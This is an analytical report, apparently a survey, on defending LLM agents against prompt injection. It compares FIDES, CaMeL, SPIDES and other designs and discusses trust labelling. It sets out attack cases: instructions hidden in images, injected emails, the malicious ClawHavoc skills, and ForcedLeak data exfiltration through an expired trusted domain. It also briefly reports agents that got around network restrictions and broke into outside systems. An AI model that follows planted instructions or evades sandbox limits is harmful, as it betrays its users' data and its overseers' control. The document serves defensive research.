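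The labelling makes these impressive results easier to achieve than they look. In the safety training data, the surrounding document is in ring 2 and only the planted instruction is in ring 3, so the model learns to ignore exactly the words the program has already marked. An email program doesn't know which sentence of a message is hostile, so it would have to put the whole message in ring 3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model then suppresses the legitimate content as well. If every email were in ring 3, the model would have almost nothing to summarise for the Project X request. The design would work if the program put the colleagues' emails in ring 2 and left the stranger's email in ring 3, but in that case the program could simply delete the stranger's email instead.

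The usefulness test doesn't measure this problem, because its 805 general requests don't require the model to draw facts from untrusted documents. The Llama version's answers beat the original model's 48.8 per cent of the time, about even. The researchers suggest finer rings, or milder suppression combined with a detector. Milder suppression, meaning a smaller δ, lets through more of the facts but also more of the attack.

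### Labelling text that a tool uncovers

Ring numbers also depend on the program being able to trace each piece of text to its origin. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which the program may be unable to do this. An attacker hides an instruction in the pixels or metadata of a company logo in an email signature. A text scanner finds nothing because the instruction is not yet text. Later, an image tool extracts the instruction, and one agent passes it to another as ordinary output.

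Yocam and colleagues call their defence decode-time provenance binding. "Decode" refers to this extraction, not to the model's generation of text. The defence runs entirely outside the model, in the software that handles MCP tool calls. They use it to block actions, but it could also supply the label that a source-aware model needs.

1. When a tool on a list of decoding tools returns text, the software creates a record that binds together the text, the tool's name, an untrusted label, the origin and the identifiers of any inputs.
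2. It signs the record with a key that the agents never receive.
3. It stores the record in its own ledger, marks the current context as tainted and gives the agent an identifier for the record.
4. Anything that a tool derives from the record inherits the untrusted label. If one agent sends the text to another through the software, the second agent's context becomes tainted too.
5. Just before a critical call, such as sending an email or exporting passwords, the software traces every argument back through the ledger, verifies the signatures and checks the context. It blocks the call if it finds an untrusted source that nobody has cleared.

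The software therefore attaches the label at extraction and enforces it at the critical call. The context check matters because a hijacked agent could pass a genuine, trusted value as the argument even though a hidden instruction caused the call. In one test, a version that checked only the argument's signed label allowed such a call, while the full version blocked it.

Yocam and colleagues tested 24 hidden instructions. All 24 succeeded without a defence, 15 got past a keyword scanner, and none got past the binding. A simpler taint tracker also stopped all 24, but it failed when a compromised agent forged a label being sent to another system, a forgery that the signature prevents.

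The labelling rule has a serious gap. It treats a tool's output as trusted unless the tool is on the decoding list or one of its inputs was untrusted. An ordinary mail tool is not a decoder, so a hostile instruction in plain text could be labelled trusted. The method therefore has to supplement source-based labels rather than replace them. The researchers also confirmed that leaving a decoder off the list lets the attack through.

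Blocking everything extracted from an image would also block legitimate tasks. One of the three legitimate test tasks was to pay an invoice whose number came from a scanned image, and the software refused to do so until an authorised person endorsed the number.

### Code chooses the action, the model writes the text

Shkolnikov's design combines the two approaches. A small program, the monitor, determines what the system does, while an unmodified model processes all the text. Inputs have four levels of authority, from highest to lowest: the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and web pages. The monitor takes the operation from the highest level present. It allows an outside action only if the inputs that control the action have enough authority, and this check never uses the model's answer.

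In the next step, "passivation", the model rewrites each lower-level input to remove commands and keep facts, using the higher-level inputs to judge what is relevant. The program then wraps each result in a block with a random marker and a label for its level, and the model writes the answer from these blocks.

In one example, the operator wants a summary of the Sydney Opera House that covers guided tours. A web page mentions tours in several languages but also contains an instruction to output only "ACCESS GRANTED". The final answer includes the tours, with a web source credited, and omits the command. Zhang and colleagues' design would have suppressed the whole page.

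Shkolnikov proves the part about actions by checking 8,729 combinations of inputs and showing that longer chains can't raise an input's level. No low-level input can change the operation or authorise an action, whatever the model does. This works because content never influences the choice of action, so the design, like a fixed plan, can't handle an emailed to-do list.

The paper measures resistance in the model's text, counting a "leak" whenever the answer carries out an injected instruction, even if no private data escapes. On new material, a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters resisted 27 per cent of injections without the defence and 94 per cent with it. In one failure, the model was asked to summarise the relationship between two characters and wrote a haiku instead.

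The defence reportedly reduced success on clean tasks from 77 to 73 per cent. That is a difference of one task out of 30, so the true drop could be noticeably larger or zero. Resistance to planted false facts rose from 67 to 82 per cent, but the sample was too small to establish that the defence helped.

Shkolnikov then had a larger Gemma model adapt its attacks over ten attempts in each of 30 scenarios. The system resisted in 87 per cent of the scenarios, with a plausible range of 70 to 95 per cent. An attacker with a reconstructed copy of the passivation step did no better than one that saw only the answers, and none of the attacks triggered an action. However, ten attempts per scenario is a small number.

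For the Project X request, this design would guarantee the correct recipient if the address came from a source with enough authority. It would also make an accurate summary likely.

### The case for relying on the model

Strict isolation has drawbacks, and it may add little protection if models become good enough at ignoring injections. *CapLite* (2026) measured 93,700 tokens per task for CaMeL, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for controls outside the model, but acknowledges that they can be expensive to build and can make agents slower and less useful. It also acknowledges that defences inside the model can prevent many attacks.

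Recent models are much more resistant to indirect injection than their predecessors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the model withstood 99.79 per cent of automated indirect injections, up from 96.23 per cent, and scored 99.99 per cent on tests of the instruction hierarchy. When the security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

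Anthropic has reported even lower figures. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test, 2.0 per cent of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

Some independent results are consistent with this. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an attacker that kept rewriting its injections failed in all 900 attempts on Claude Sonnet 5. The same kind of attacker beat GPT-4.1-mini's best prompt-based defence within 50 attempts.

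### The case against

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* predicts the opposite, that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The paper calls this a conjecture and supports it mainly with the record of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each failure.

Defences have a poor record against adaptive attackers. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes two studies from 2025. In the first, adaptive attackers beat each of eight published defences more than half the time. In the second, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences tested. Most of the twelve had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says that attacks in the second study succeeded more than 95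 per cent of the time against spotlighting, a form of delimiting, and 96 per cent of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign.

The pattern continues with newer models. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to extract secrets from models over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that depended on the model eventually failed, while an output check written in ordinary code stopped all 15,000 attacks against it.

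The most informative test of current models is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which gave 16 attacking agents 20 attempts each and let them share notes and copy one another's best injections. In each of the 100 scenarios, the injection had a harmless goal unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the injection is meant to make the model record some health readings. The model has to detect that the instruction came from the wrong source, because the action itself contains no danger to recognise.

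With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the share of scenarios in which each model held out was as follows.

| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After all 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's strength mattered as much as the defender's. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario when the attacker was one of the three Flash models. This makes the Claude Sonnet 5 result less reassuring, since the attacker in that test was GPT-4.1-mini.

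The results from Kurakin and colleagues show that models which do very well on collections of older attacks can still fail to keep sources apart. Recent Gemini models had failed less than 1 per cent of the time on attacks from Gray Swan's competition. The results do not estimate how often real thefts would succeed, because the researchers switched off Google's safeguards outside the model, and a model might resist a request to steal money more firmly than a request to record a blood pressure.

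System cards also tend to report averages or small numbers of attempts. If a model resists 99.79 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. Results can change with the setting. VentureBeat reported, citing Anthropic's February system card, that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical interface with safeguards on, attackers had succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time by the 200th attempt.

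### What the impossibility proofs cover

Several papers try to settle the dispute with a proof. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that if a system distinguishes commands from data only by their content, an attacker can always write data that passes for a command. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that represent commands and data in the same way. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Defense Trilemma* that, under certain mathematical conditions, no filter in front of a model can both leave harmless prompts unchanged and make every output safe.

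None of these proofs rules out every defence inside a model. Bhatt and colleagues leave open better training and new architectures. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem assumes that nothing outside the text identifies its source, whereas Zhang and colleagues' program supplies ring numbers that an attacker can't forge. But the model still learns how much weight to give those numbers. Only an infinite δ would completely block attention to ring 3, and the model would then lose the facts in that ring as well as the instructions.

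*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that even perfect separation of instructions from data would let false data into tool calls. It would also be too strict for agents that need to follow software documentation.

Outside controls can also fail. The same paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents got around their network restrictions during internal tests with some safeguards off. The agents went through a shared software-package service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper attributes this to incomplete enforcement, because the restrictions covered direct connections but not requests that the package service made for the agents. A policy check can guarantee that its rules are followed only if every route to an action passes through it.

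### Using both

On present evidence, an agent that can move money or release private files shouldn't rely on the model alone. A success rate of 2 per cent within 15 attempts is low when one attacker targets one user, but an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. Enforcement outside the model may also come to use fewer tokens. *CapLite*'s own defence used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the undefended agent, with no successful attacks and about the same usefulness as CaMeL. That removes much of the objection to token use, but the objection about flexibility remains.

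If an agent can only draft text for its user to read, a robust model may be enough, and the usefulness lost through strict isolation could outweigh the harm it prevents.

A robust model can also protect the wording of messages by stopping an injected instruction from rewriting the summary in the Project X email. A policy can't do this if it lets the body of the email depend on untrusted text.

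## What tests show about security and lost usefulness

Labels and isolation make an agent safer by blocking some actions, including some the user wanted. Most published figures on this trade-off come from one benchmark, AgentDojo.

### AgentDojo and the FIDES test

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. The version that Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. A user task is an ordinary request, such as checking the reviews of a Paris hotel and booking it if its rating is above 4. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as getting someone invited to the company's Slack.

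For the security test, the researchers paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment. They planted the injections with an attack called Tool Knowledge, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and spells out which calls to make. Functions written for each task then checked whether the agent had completed the user's request and whether it had achieved the attacker's goal. The main test used GPT-4o as the planner.

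| Agent | Successful attacks, as scored by AgentDojo | After correction by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 160 | 152 |
| Plain agent that first discards tools it doesn't need | 25 | 20 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 23 | 21 |
| Variables only, no policy checks | 12 | 0 |
| Plain agent with policy checks | 20 | 0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 3 | 0 |

(For the plain agent with policy checks, the paper's figures for the four environments add up to 18, not 20.)

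Hiding untrusted text stopped most of the attacks before any policy check. The other 21 succeeded because the FIDES planner can open a variable and read its contents, and without policy checks nothing limits what the planner does next.

The paper's claim that almost all attacks succeeded against the plain agent seems too strong. *SPA* reports 949 attack runs on AgentDojo. If Costa and colleagues made about as many, the 152 successful attacks would be roughly one in six.

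### What the corrections removed

Costa and colleagues read through the successful attacks and removed those they considered misjudged. These were of three types:

- AgentDojo scored some attacks as successful when the agent merely requested a tool, even though the policy then blocked the call. The Slack invitation was one of these.
- The policy allowed some of the attacker's actions, such as creating a calendar event with no other participants, or posting a message without links to people who could already read its contents.
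- Some injections changed only the wording of the agent's answer, for example by making it gush about a particular place to visit.

The first correction is clearly right. The other two are more debatable, because the attacker did achieve the injection's goal. A hotel owner who makes a travel agent recommend the hotel has carried out a useful attack, even if every tool call was legitimate. The zeros in the table mean that no attack broke the policy, but some attacks still achieved their goal.

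The policies were also looser than the full trusted-action policy. For payments, password changes and most other consequential tools, the program checked only whether the decision to call the tool came from a trusted context, and ignored the labels of the arguments. If a quarantined model had copied a fraudster's account number out of an invoice, these policies would have allowed a payment to that account. AgentDojo's injections mostly try to make the agent take extra steps, so they did little to test this weakness.

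### The cost in completed tasks

The next table gives the percentage of user tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Plain agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

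Policy checks cut the plain agent's average task completion rate across the four environments from 84 to 42 per cent. In Slack, it completed nearly four fifths fewer tasks, because reading almost any message taints its context. FIDES averaged 50 per cent with the same kind of checks, so hiding untrusted text recovered about a fifth of the loss.

Travel is the exception. Many travel tasks leak no private data and need only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context under that condition, so the plain agent lost no usefulness. FIDES still had to work with variables, which GPT-4o did badly. It mixed up variable names and made unnecessary calls. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but GPT-4o fetched the list of channels anyway and encountered untrusted data.

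OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled variables better. With policy checks on, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks with o1, compared with 75 per cent for the plain agent. Across all four environments, FIDES averaged 61 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the plain agent with checks and 84 per cent for the plain agent without them. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES with o1 did only 6.3 per cent worse than a plain agent, but they turned off policy checks for both agents in that comparison, so the figure reflects the effect of using variables but not the effect of blocked actions.

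A better model can't remove all of the remaining loss in usefulness. Many of the failed banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and do what it said, which the defense is designed to prevent.

Completion rates also include some lucky guesses. An agent restricted to variables, with no way to read untrusted text, still completed 43 per cent of travel tasks with GPT-4o. In some of these, it guessed which hotel had the best reviews. In a banking task, it had to find the price of a New Year's gift and picked the only payment dated 1 January without seeing what the payment was for.

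### Results on current models

GPT-4o and o1 are long out of date. Kolluri and colleagues later tested FIDES and Prudentia with o3-mini, which is also old. FIDES completed about half of AgentDojo's tasks unaided, and Prudentia completed somewhat more.

AgentDojo's attacks are also outdated. Kravchenko and colleagues left the benchmark out of their 2026 evaluation because current models resist its injections without any defence, so adding one would show little benefit. They instead used two other sets of tasks, one built around company workflows. Their system completed between 64 and 91 per cent of the tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

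The most useful recent test is in *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which adapts FIDES to agents that browse the web. Ordinary web pages carry no trust labels, and one page can contain a shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card number. In SPIDES, the user lists the websites whose operators they trust, and those operators label each part of a page with its integrity and permitted readers. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

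The researchers built 28 linked websites, called MicroNet, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Whenever an attacker's instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's next actions with the ones the attacker wanted, so the model's own resistance didn't affect the results. The results therefore won't go out of date when models get better or attackers get more persuasive.

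No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models tested. Against an undefended agent, between 57.5 and 95.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, but that range applies to this worst case and doesn't measure how often the models would be fooled in practice. The completion rates below combine the paper's results for two groups of tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, SPIDES |
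|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

The gain with Claude Opus 5.5 came from avoiding some refusals. Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked some of the undefended agent's responses because it had read attachments containing passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES hid the attachments from the main model.

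These completion rates look much better than those of FIDES on AgentDojo, but they depend on the user's approvals. SPIDES prompted the user for approval 1.84 times per completed task, and the test assumed that the user approved every request when there was no attack and refused the harmful ones during an attack. In the original FIDES test, a call that broke the policy stayed blocked.

MicroNet also tests UCM, a rival defence that hides untrusted text but lets the planner read short, restricted answers from a quarantined model, such as a number or a choice from a list. UCM stopped every injected instruction, but when the attacker supplied false data instead, 43 to 63 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Only six scenarios tested this, so the exact rates mean little, but they confirm that a short answer can be harmful without containing an instruction. SPIDES stopped these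 attacks because it lowers the context label when the planner reads a hidden value.

### CaMeL, Prompt Flow Integrity and SPA

Willison quotes CaMeL's developers as writing that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Nikolaou and colleagues later ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 user tasks, without injections, as a baseline for their own system, CaMeLoT. CaMeL completed only 49 tasks, or 51 per cent. It did best on the workspace tasks, completing 28 of 40, and worst on the Slack tasks, completing 6 of 21.

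In 22 of the 97 tasks, both systems allowed the plans to run, but the plans didn't do what the user had asked. Nikolaou and colleagues expect a stronger planning model to fix many of these failures. Both systems blocked another 17 tasks for breaking a policy. There were no attacks, so all 17 refusals were false alarms from the user's point of view.

Kim and colleagues tested Prompt Flow Integrity, which splits work between a trusted and an untrusted agent, on a modified version of the AgentDojo benchmark. They replaced some hotel ratings with user reviews, which are easier to fake, and added attacks that supply false information or phishing links. Their main measure was the share of tasks the agent completed without any attack on them succeeding. The plain agent scored 12 per cent and theirs scored 62 per cent. The plain agent completed 81 per cent of tasks if security is disregarded.

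Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the system warned the user about it. This count is generous because fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused an obviously dangerous command. The system raised about 1.5 warnings per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked before every tool call. When it failed at tasks that the plain agent could do, the model had usually misused the placeholders for untrusted data, as GPT-4o did with FIDES. Kim and colleagues also used models from 2024, so this part of the lost usefulness has probably shrunk.

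SPA's results depended heavily on how strict its policy was. With plans fixed in advance but no label checks, it completed 53 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, and four of the 949 attacks succeeded, all involving the same banking task. Turning on the label checks stopped those four attacks but reduced completion to 29 per cent. About half of all runs ended because the plan passed untrusted output to a tool that required trusted arguments. The policies in the FIDES test did not check argument labels for most tools, which probably explains much of the difference between the two systems.

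| Defence | Test conditions | Completed without the defence | Completed with it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, o1, no approvals | 84% | 61% | Not measured |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not measured | 51% | Not measured |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | Altered AgentDojo, with warnings to the user | 81% | 62% | 1.9 times the tokens, 1.6 times the time |
| SPA | AgentDojo | 53%, with fixed plans but no label checks | 29% | Not measured |
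| SPIDES | MicroNet, five models, all approvals granted | 58–91% | 67–86% | About twice the money |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences because they differ in the model, the tasks, the policy and whether a person was available to approve a blocked call. Any one of these can move the result by 20 points or more. Token use also varies. On a set of command-shell tasks, Prompt Flow Integrity used 3.5 times as many tokens as the plain agent, because the trusted agent kept issuing new commands when the untrusted one couldn't answer a question. *CapLite* measured CaMeL's token use at more than three times that of an undefended agent.

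### Labels that were right by construction

AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues had to add them. They marked a field as untrusted if any injection task in the benchmark used it. For example, if one attack came through an email body, they marked all email bodies as untrusted. They chose this rule to get a clear baseline and considered more realistic ones, such as relying on authenticated sender addresses.

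The rule guarantees that no attack in the test can appear in a field labelled trusted. The test can therefore show whether the program tracks labels and applies policies correctly, but not how often a real labeller would label an attack as trusted. A deployed system seems more likely to fail through such labelling errors.

The effect on usefulness is harder to judge. Fields that no attack happened to use count as trusted, even if an outsider could write to them, which makes the agent look more capable than it should. But every colleague's email counts as untrusted because some stranger's email is hostile. A company that trusted its own staff's authenticated mail would block fewer actions for the Project X request than the benchmark does.

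Kolluri and colleagues reused the FIDES policies for their AgentDojo tests. Zverev and colleagues labelled MicroNet more carefully, element by element, but they wrote the labels and the attacks for the same set of websites. They also found a realistic source of error in the software that turns a web page into text for the model. A simple conversion can merge a stranger's review into the paragraph around it and give the review the wrong label. They changed the software to keep a separate label for each stretch of text, so the error doesn't appear in their results.

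The SPIDES paper describes what other mistakes would cause. If the user leaves a bank off the list of trusted sites, SPIDES treats the user's account details there as public. If the user adds a hostile site to the list, that site's operator can mark an injection as trusted.

### Testing with wrong labels

A more realistic test would need several things that AgentDojo and MicroNet lack.

- A labeller that a company could actually deploy would assign the labels, using evidence such as mail headers or repository permissions. Whoever sets it up shouldn't know which fields the attacks will use.
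- Separate, carefully checked labels would show how often the labeller is wrong in each direction.
- The attacker would know the labelling rules and aim for their weak points, for example by taking over a colleague's account, editing an issue after a maintainer has approved it, or getting an honest employee to forward a message.
- The results would give successful attacks, tasks completed unaided and requests for approval separately, at several levels of labelling error.

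An attacker can target the inputs a labeller gets wrong, which matters more than the labeller's average accuracy. If a labeller is right about 99 per cent of emails but all its errors involve one kind of forwarded message, an attacker can use that kind of message every time.

No published test on AgentDojo or MicroNet appears to meet these conditions. Xu and colleagues came closest when they damaged the records behind an agent's saved memories. Deleting source records blocked legitimate actions but let no attack through, because their program treats a missing field as having the most restrictive value. When they forged user confirmations, the attack success rate was nearly as high as the share of confirmations forged. But they chose that share themselves, whereas a real attacker would forge the one record the attack needed.

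*The Envelope Layer* (2026) tested false labels that a model reads as part of a message. When a forged label made a strong claim about the message's origin, the share of harmful requests that Claude failed to refuse rose from 13 to 52 per cent. According to the paper, this result doesn't carry over to signed labels, which the receiver can verify. The paper also doesn't measure what happens when a program enforces the label. In that case, a false "trusted" label would pass the integrity check every time, and only the model's resistance or a separate rule about private data could stop the attack.

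## Why it is hard to decide what counts as trusted

A company that installs one of these defences has to choose its own labels, and many inputs don't fit either "trusted" or "untrusted". For the Project X request, the stranger's email is easy to label, but a colleague's email is harder. A thief may be using the colleague's account, or the message may quote a client whose figures the manager may want to see.

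### A known origin doesn't establish good intent

GitHub trusts private repositories by default, but this fails when somebody steals a member's account or an honest employee copies outside text into an issue. In both cases GitHub correctly records which account posted the text but wrongly labels the text as trusted.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an authenticated origin may justify looser restrictions, but only if a policy explicitly allows it, and that the program should still check each action. The paper gives the example of signed API documentation. A sensible policy might let an agent follow that documentation when writing code for the service, but not when deciding where to send files. GitHub Next similarly relies on a network firewall, a sandbox and limits on the agent's output to contain the damage if a maintainer's account is stolen.

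A project can require a second person to review each change, so that one stolen account isn't enough to alter its content. This limits the harm but doesn't make the "trusted" label any more accurate, because a reviewer may see nothing odd in a paragraph that a colleague copied from a website.

### One message with several authors

Suppose Priya emails Alex a request to move Thursday's meeting, then writes "The client sent the update below" and pastes in three paragraphs from the client. The email passes the checks on her company's domain. If Alex's assistant trusts the whole email, the client can steer the assistant, but distrusting the whole email would mean distrusting Priya's request too.

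Separate labels for the two parts would solve this, but the program has to find the boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the tokens a model reads don't show which stretches of text should share a label. It suggests using the boundaries between messages, the role markers, or the web address each piece came from. These work because a program created them. An email body usually has only conventions, such as a line giving the date and the original sender, which anyone can type or leave out.

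A program can safely use such conventions to lower trust but not to raise it. It can mark everything below "the client wrote" as untrusted, but it can't safely treat everything above that line as Priya's own work, since she may have pasted a sentence there too.

The cautious alternative labels the whole message according to its least trusted possible author, which loses useful distinctions. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a password-reset link from the mailbox. Costa and colleagues report that the agent failed to return the right link because it couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. They suggest a planner that accepts links only from trusted addresses and perhaps works out the valid domains from the user's request. That would help when a stranger emails the wrong link, but not when a trusted colleague forwards it.

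### Text that the user pastes

Most systems trust the user's message, even when part of it came from a website or a marketing link, as in the earlier examples.

OpenAI addressed part of this in the first version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to the passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a model should assume by default that attachments, tool outputs and quoted text in any message contain untrusted data, and should treat any instructions in them as information rather than as commands to follow. This helps separate the user's own words from words the user is passing on. But people often paste text without quotation marks, and the rule only works if the model follows it.

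The program that provides the text box can distinguish typing from pasting, so it could label pasted or pre-filled text as untrusted before the model receives it. But people also paste text they want the agent to follow, such as a to-do list from their manager or their own notes from another window. The program would then have to ask the user whether to trust the pasted text, and a user who said yes would also be vouching for any hidden instruction they hadn't noticed.

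### Tasks that require obeying outside content

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow a stranger's instructions. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, try to define when this is legitimate. One of their four requirements is that every action trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. If the user explicitly delegates trust to outside content, for example by saying "follow this recipe", actions from that content are authorised "within the delegated scope".

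The definition doesn't explain how to work out the scope. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the December electricity bill, and a file gives the amount and the account number. The request plausibly covers one payment to the electricity company for roughly the usual amount. It doesn't cover changing the user's password. But if an attacker replaces the account number in the file, the agent still makes one payment as the bill directs, and only the user's unstated assumption about who will be paid puts that payment outside the request.

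The problem is worse when the request is vaguer. If the user says "read the file and follow its instructions", even the password change is arguably within scope, so an attack could satisfy the definition. Wang and colleagues call this mis-authorisation, meaning that the user accidentally permits the agent to obey an injected instruction.

FIDES refuses these tasks, including two AgentDojo banking tasks in which the agent has to read a file and then schedule a transaction or update the user's details. Refusing is reasonable because the program has no evidence of who wrote the file, but a banking assistant that can't act on a bill has limited value. Kairos instead refers such actions to a second model, but adaptive attackers sometimes fooled that model.

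It seems best to settle the scope before the agent opens the file. Wang and colleagues propose that, before work starts, the system check the user's request for ambiguity and excessive permissions and ask about any it finds. At that point no outside text has influenced the questions. For the bill, the user might agree to one payment of up to £150 to a payee already on their list. The file could then supply the amount and date, but not a new account.

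*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares deciding what an agent should trust with the way web browsers handle scripts from other sites. Browsers run these scripts but let the site's owner restrict which ones load and what embedded pages may do. The owner sets these rules in advance, which is harder for an agent's user, who often hasn't worked out what the job involves.

Limits set in advance don't help much with a first payment to a new supplier, because the agent has to get the new account number from the document. They also work better for short, familiar tasks than for following long guides. Installing software from a web page's instructions may require almost any command, and a user who could list the right commands beforehand would have little need for the guide.

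### Tool descriptions and downloadable skills

A tool's description is an instruction by design. The planner reads it to decide when to call the tool and what arguments to give. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted. Chinaei ranks them below everything else:

tool descriptions < untrusted tool output < trusted tool output < user input < system instructions

Chinaei gives tool descriptions the lowest trust level because a malicious or compromised server can rewrite them. But an agent's prompt normally includes tool descriptions, and data drawn from several sources takes the lowest trust level among those sources. If a program applied this rule to the whole prompt, every action would get the lowest level. To avoid this, the program has to leave the descriptions out of the calculation or get someone to approve them first.

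Skills raise the same problem on a larger scale. A skill is a downloadable package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Qu and colleagues describe ClawHavoc, a campaign against ClawHub, the skill marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Attackers published skills that looked like wallet, trading and productivity tools but stole passwords and cryptocurrency. The paper puts the number of malicious skills at over 1,000 in one place and at "hundreds" in another. It also cites an audit of 42,447 skills, which found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of them. The audit shows that a marketplace listing is poor evidence of quality, but it doesn't estimate how many skills are hostile, since most vulnerabilities are mistakes.

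Qu and colleagues want each tool or skill to do only what it declares, and existing methods enforce this in part. Analysing the code before installation can miss disguised behaviour. A sandbox limits what a skill can reach, but a skill that sorts email needs access to the mailbox and can misuse it. Qu and colleagues suggest running tools in a monitored environment and comparing their behaviour with their descriptions. A skill might also contain only English text, which leaves no code to analyse, and the agent itself would then make any harmful calls.

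The practical approach is to treat a skill or tool description like other third-party software. Someone approves a fixed version, and the program stores a fingerprint of it and requests approval again if the text changes. The skill gets only the permissions it needs. The fingerprint check catches silent updates, which matters because MCP servers can change their tools mid-conversation. The person approving the first version must still recognise whether it is bad.

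### Authority to instruct and factual reliability

A single "trusted" label does not distinguish between a source's reliability and its authority to instruct the agent. A national weather service is a reliable source on tomorrow's rain but has no authority to tell an agent to cancel a meeting. The user has that authority but may misremember the manager's email address.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a "chain of command" for reconciling conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level, which the model uses to decide what takes priority. This ranking deals only with authority, so a message's level is not evidence that the facts in it are right or wrong.

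Rules for individual fields, as in AuthGuard-R, come closest to a solution, because the agent can use a camera's report that a door is shut without letting the camera change the destination. This works when the information ends up in a known field, but not when the agent has to form a judgement from a whole document, for example when reviewing a paper or ranking products.

Qu and colleagues propose a requirement for those cases, which they call Judgment Integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted material that the agent has to read, and J(q, d) the agent's decision. An attacker adds some text δ. If δ is irrelevant to the task, the decision must stay the same:

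J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every task-irrelevant δ

One example is a paper whose authors add a sentence claiming that leading experts consider it the best work in the field. That sentence shouldn't affect the review because it doesn't change the paper's contribution.

The formula makes clear how to treat flattery, but not lies. Text counts as irrelevant if it doesn't change the answer "that a correct reasoner would produce". Suppose a supplier's email falsely states that the goods have arrived. On one reading, the agent must ignore this statement because it doesn't change whether the goods arrived, but the agent can't do that if the email is its only evidence. On another reading, the statement is relevant because a careful reasoner who had only the email would believe it, so the requirement doesn't protect the agent from the lie. On either reading, the agent needs a second source, such as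 the warehouse's records.

No existing defence guarantees the requirement even for flattery, because an agent can't judge a document while keeping it out of its reasoning. Qu and colleagues assessed eleven systems and found that five give partial protection and six, including CaMeL, give none.

### Trust that goes stale

A correct trust label can become wrong over time. In September 2025, Noma published an attack called ForcedLeak on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with customer records. The attack began with Web-to-Lead, a form that lets the public send in sales enquiries.

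1. The attacker submits an enquiry with hidden instructions in it.
2. An employee later asks the agent to process the enquiry.
3. The agent follows the instructions, collects customer data and puts it into the web address of an image.
4. Loading the image sends the data to the server at that address.

Salesforce's security policy restricted which outside domains could receive such requests, but SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce had let one of the trusted domains expire. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* says the researchers registered it for five dollars. In a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, they said such a domain "retains its trusted status while being under malicious control".

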